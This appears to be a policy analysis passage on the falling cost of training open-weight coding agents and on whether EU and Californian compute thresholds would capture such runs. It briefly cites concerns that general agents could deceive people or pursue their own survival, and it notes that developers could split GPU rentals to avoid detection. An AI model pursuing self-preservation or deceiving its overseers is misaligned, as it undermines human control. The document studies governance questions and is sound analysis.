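| Change | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation instead of RL | DeepSWE and SERA, both from Qwen3-32B | 13 times cheaper |
| Cheaper teacher | SWE-smith trajectory from Claude 3.7 Sonnet ($0.52) or GLM-4.5-Air (about $0.15) | 3.5 times cheaper |
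| Teacher with fuller reasoning | about 5,000 SERA trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (30.0%) or GLM-4.5-Air (38.5%) | 8.5 points higher |
| Free trajectories | CoderForge, before and after the data was published | 10 to 17 times cheaper |
| Newer base model | Qwen3-8B trained by SERA (31.7%) and untrained Qwen3.5-9B (46.2%) | 14.5 points higher |
| GPU rent | H100 at $2.00 and $2.74 an hour | 1.4 times more expensive |

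These effects overlap and can't be multiplied together. SERA's advantage over DeepSWE, for example, already includes the benefit of a good cheap teacher.

Better teachers made the data both cheaper and better. On SERA's curve, gaining 8.5 points takes about eleven times the spending, so choosing GLM-4.5-Air over Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably saved more through better data than through its lower price. The newer Claude 4 Sonnet was a much better teacher. With 5,319 trajectories from it, SERA's method reached 48.5% at 64,000 tokens of context, close to the 49.9% of BugPilot, a method that relies on tests and used slightly more data from the same teacher.

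Prices fall most abruptly when data becomes free, as with CoderForge's release. Unlike a drop in GPU rental prices, this drop is permanent, because others can keep copies of the data.

Newer base models probably contributed most to the fall in price, although nobody counts them in the cost of training an agent. The effect is just as clear among large models, since Kimi K3 beat SWE-1.7 before Cognition had done any work on K3. Moonshot and Alibaba pay for these improvements, so the price falls for people who download the models only as long as such companies keep publishing them. A newer base model can also make old data less useful, as happened with SWE-smith's trajectories and Qwen3-32B.

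GPU rental prices rose in 2026, which worked against the fall in costs. The 16,000-trajectory version of SERA costs $2,987 on GPUs rented at $2 an hour, but would cost about $4,100 at the October price of $2.74. If the teacher model is instead billed at z.ai's listed prices, the same version costs $1,469 with training at $2 an hour. The October price would add about $330 to that total, because it affects only training.

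## Whether limits on compute would catch these runs

The European Union and California both use training compute, the total FLOP used to train a model, to decide which developers to regulate, and both count compute spent on modifying an existing model. Neither forbids turning a model into an agent, but developers above a threshold have duties such as documenting the model, assessing its risks and reporting accidents. The rules are still a useful test of whether a compute limit could catch these runs, because they specify which compute counts and set a threshold.

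### The European third and the Californian 10²⁶

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it. Someone who modifies the model also becomes a provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The numerical test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

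A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model counts as a systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. The European Commission expected few modifications to meet the threshold at first, and its *General FAQ* describes modifiers becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The Commission repeats the one-third test on its AI Act help desk. Its guidelines aren't legally binding, but it bases its enforcement on them and has had the power to fine providers since August 2026.

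Most modifiers who exceeded the compute threshold would have to document the modification and its training data and have a copyright policy. If the original model poses a systemic risk, the modifier would also have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Models made only for scientific research are exempt, which probably covers many of the university projects.

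California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, sets one fixed threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

The duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. On a plain reading, someone who downloads a model above the threshold and trains it for another week isn't a frontier developer, because another company did nearly all the computing. The wording leaves some room for dispute because the model's total includes the original run. The strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

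California's legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies might become dangerous and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and consider whether outsiders could verify who the law covers.

### How far DeepSWE is from the line

Together AI and Agentica trained DeepSWE from Qwen3-32B on 64 H100s for six days, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. The Commission's formula for working out compute from hardware is

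C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of processors, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each processor and U the share of that peak it reaches. If DeepSWE's GPUs ran at 40% of their peak, the result is

64 × 518,400 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP

The real figure is probably lower, because reinforcement learning rarely keeps GPUs that busy. The Commission assumes 50% utilization in its examples, which would give 1.6 × 10²² FLOP.

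Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B, which has about 33 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, that took

6 × 33 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSWE used about 0.2% of the compute used to train its base model. Reaching a third would take about 1.7 million H100-hours, which is 180 times what DeepSWE used and equivalent to running 1,000 H100s for ten weeks.

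Fine-tuning on recorded text doesn't change the number of parameters, so using a third of the original training compute would take a third of the original tokens, or 12 trillion. CoderForge's model was fine-tuned on about 21 billion tokens.

The table shows what it would cost to reach each threshold on H100s at 40% of peak:

| Threshold | FLOP | H100-hours | At $2 an hour | At $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
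| EU, original compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 23,000 | $47,000 | $64,000 |
| EU, a third of Qwen3-8B | 5.9 × 10²³ | 410,000 | $830,000 | $1.1 million |
| EU, a third of Kimi K2.5 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 million | $2.7 million | $3.8 million |
| EU, a third of Qwen3-32B | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 million | $3.3 million | $4.6 million |
| EU, original compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | $4.7 million | $6.4 million |
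| SB 53 (including the original training) | 10²⁶ | 70 million | $140 million | $192 million |

Kimi K2.5 is a far stronger model than Qwen3-32B, but its threshold is lower because it uses about as many parameters for each token and Moonshot trained it on fewer tokens. The European test measures how much compute a modification adds to a model, not how capable the resulting model is.

When the original model's training compute is unknown, the threshold is about 70 times lower than the one for Qwen3-32B. DR Tulu's final run of 27,000 H100-hours would exceed this lower threshold if the GPUs averaged more than 35% of their peak throughput. The lower threshold doesn't apply to that run because Alibaba has published the number of training tokens, which lets anyone calculate the original model's training compute. But if developers of open models stopped publishing such figures, some academic projects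 could exceed the lower threshold.

### Small runs and Cursor's runs

The same method can be applied to other projects. The figures for SERA, DeepSWE, Nebius and DR Tulu assume 40% of peak speed and are probably too high:

| Run | Compute added | Original compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERA, 16,000 trajectories, data and training | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.03% |
| CoderForge, training only | 4.0 × 10²¹ | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.06% |
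| DeepSWE | 1.3 × 10²² | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.2% |
| Nebius, 72-billion-parameter model | 3–9 × 10²² | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.4–1.1% |
| DR Tulu, final RL run | 3.8 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 2% |
| Composer 2 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 300% |
| Composer 2.5 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 570% |

By Cursor's own ratio, Composer 2 exceeds the European line by a factor of nine. It probably also counts as a model with systemic risk, which the Commission presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who starts from existing weights has to include the compute used to train them, which brings Composer 2's total to about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Composer 2 reaches only about a quarter of California's threshold, and Composer 2.5 reaches about 40%.

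None of the projects in the table falls between 2% and 300%, so moving the European threshold to 10% or 100% would make no difference to them. To catch DeepSWE, the Commission would have to lower it below 0.2%, and CoderForge's better agent would still fall short of it. A threshold of 0.05% would catch both, but for Qwen3-32B that is only 18 billion tokens of extra training. A company adapting the model to medical texts or to a less common language might easily use that much.

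### Compute that doesn't count

The Commission has a broad and a narrow definition of training compute. The narrow one, which applies to models without systemic risk, counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. Reinforcement learning spends most of its GPU time generating rollouts, and it's unclear whether that compute counts. In the Tmax run, only two of eight machines updated the model. If rollouts don't count and DeepSWE divided its GPUs the same way, its share would fall to about 0.05%.

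The broad definition, used to decide whether a model is a systemic risk, also counts the compute used to generate private training data, including data the developer discarded. It excludes compute used for generating public data, training any teacher model, evaluation and failed experiments. Together AI published CoderForge's trajectories, so the compute used to generate that $130,000 data set wouldn't count under either definition.

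OpenSWE is a more extreme case. Building its environments cost $865,000 in GPU time, or about 430,000 GPU-hours at $2 each, while training the larger of the two models took perhaps 2,500 GPU-hours. Only the training counts under the narrow definition.

*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guide by compliance professionals, warns that the one-third test may miss modifications that use little compute but substantially change a model's risks. Agent training looks like a good example. CoderForge raised Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.4%, far above where it started, using less than a thousandth of the model's original training compute.

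The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the European Commission could still decide that a much smaller modification had changed a model's capabilities significantly. It can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk whatever its compute, and it notes that autonomy and tool use can be decisive. But designation requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and none of the academic agents comes close.

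### The case for tools and the case against

Some researchers would restrict agents themselves instead of compute. Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), argue that AI companies should stop trying to build agents that can do almost anything a person can. They fear that such agents could deceive people or pursue goals that no one gave them, such as their own survival. They propose a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would help researchers without acting on its own. It could also serve as a guardrail against agents that other people build, so the proposal doesn't depend on everyone giving them up.

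The essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that developers would stick to tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that a system that acts on its own and learns from the results will be more intelligent, efficient and valuable than one that leaves every action to a person. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that models trained to be more effective tend to behave more like agents anyway, and that companies encourage this because customers want it. The commercial argument fits what open-weight developers have done. Moonshot trains its models extensively as agents before publishing them, and Cursor and Cognition then pay for more of this training.

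*llms as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that it might be safer to speed up agents and slow down tools. It argues that if tools keep improving while agents are held back, the first agent someone builds can use all the planning ability accumulated in the tools, so the jump in capability is larger. This conclusion assumes that agents are more or less inevitable, and Bengio and colleagues are trying to persuade companies and governments that they aren't.

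For open-weight models, the disagreement is partly about how much it costs to turn a model into an agent. If conversion is cheap, a rule that allows only tools fails as soon as a developer publishes the weights. A defender of the rule can reply that cheap conversions produce only modestly capable agents, and that a run large enough to produce a dangerous one would be hard to hide.

### Is conversion cheap without a teacher?

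Older models come closest to the tools that such a rule would allow. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved about 6% of SWE-bench Verified before agent training, and SWE-World raised that to 55.0%. Conversions like this are cheap largely because the model being trained can imitate a stronger agent, and there would be no such agent to imitate if every developer had published only tools.

The Nebius project shows roughly what a team can do in that situation. Its 72-billion-parameter model learned only from its own attempts, and its score rose from 11.4% to 39.0%. The training cost very roughly $55,000 to $165,000, which most hobbyists can't afford but a small company easily could. It used at most about 1% of the compute that went into training the original model. A rule introduced now wouldn't impose this extra cost, because people have already downloaded many capable agents and could keep using them as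 teachers.

### Modest results and strong base models

Cheap conversions of the models that academics have used produce only modest agents. The best 32-billion-parameter agents solve around 60% of SWE-bench Verified, where most tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. OpenThinkerAgent solved only 26.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0. These scores are unremarkable for a free model by late 2026.

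But the base model seems to limit the result more than the budget does. Repeating DeepSWE's 200 steps with Kimi K3 would cost about $82,000. If Moonshot trained K3 on roughly as many tokens as K2.5, the run would again use about 0.2% of the original training compute, because training compute rises in proportion to active parameters at both stages. So the European test would give the same result for both runs, although DeepSWE started from a model that solves about a quarter of SWE-bench Verified and the K3 run would start from one of the best open models.

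No one has published the most relevant experiment, which would be to take a model as strong as Kimi K3 but with no agent training and cheaply turn it into an agent. It might do very well, since it would already know far more than Qwen3-32B about software and how to plan. But the two OLMo-2 versions gained very unevenly, so we can't confidently predict either a good or a poor result. Training for long tasks would probably cost more, since Cognition's training on a large cluster raised Kimi K3 by only about six points on Terminal-Bench 4.

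A limit on modification would hardly matter for the real Kimi K3, because it is already a capable agent and people can use it as one without modifying it. A rule that allowed only tools would have to apply to Moonshot before it published the weights.

### Would anyone notice an expensive run?

A cloud company has little reason to think about a customer who rents 64 H100s for six days. It would notice one who rented 1,000 for ten weeks, but it couldn't tell from the rental alone whether the customer was training an agent, a translation system or something else.

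Reinforcement learning is also easy to spread across locations. Cognition, for example, generated rollouts in four countries. A regulator looking for a single big customer could miss such a run unless cloud companies in different countries pooled their records. Companies like Cursor and Cognition have little reason to hide their runs, since they advertise their models and how much compute went into them. But a secretive developer could split its rentals or buy its own GPUs.

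Hosted training services such as Tinker are easier to supervise, because the service holds the weights and processes every token of the training data. It could recognise tool calls and refuse to train on them, but the customer could still download the same open-weight model and rent eight GPUs elsewhere.
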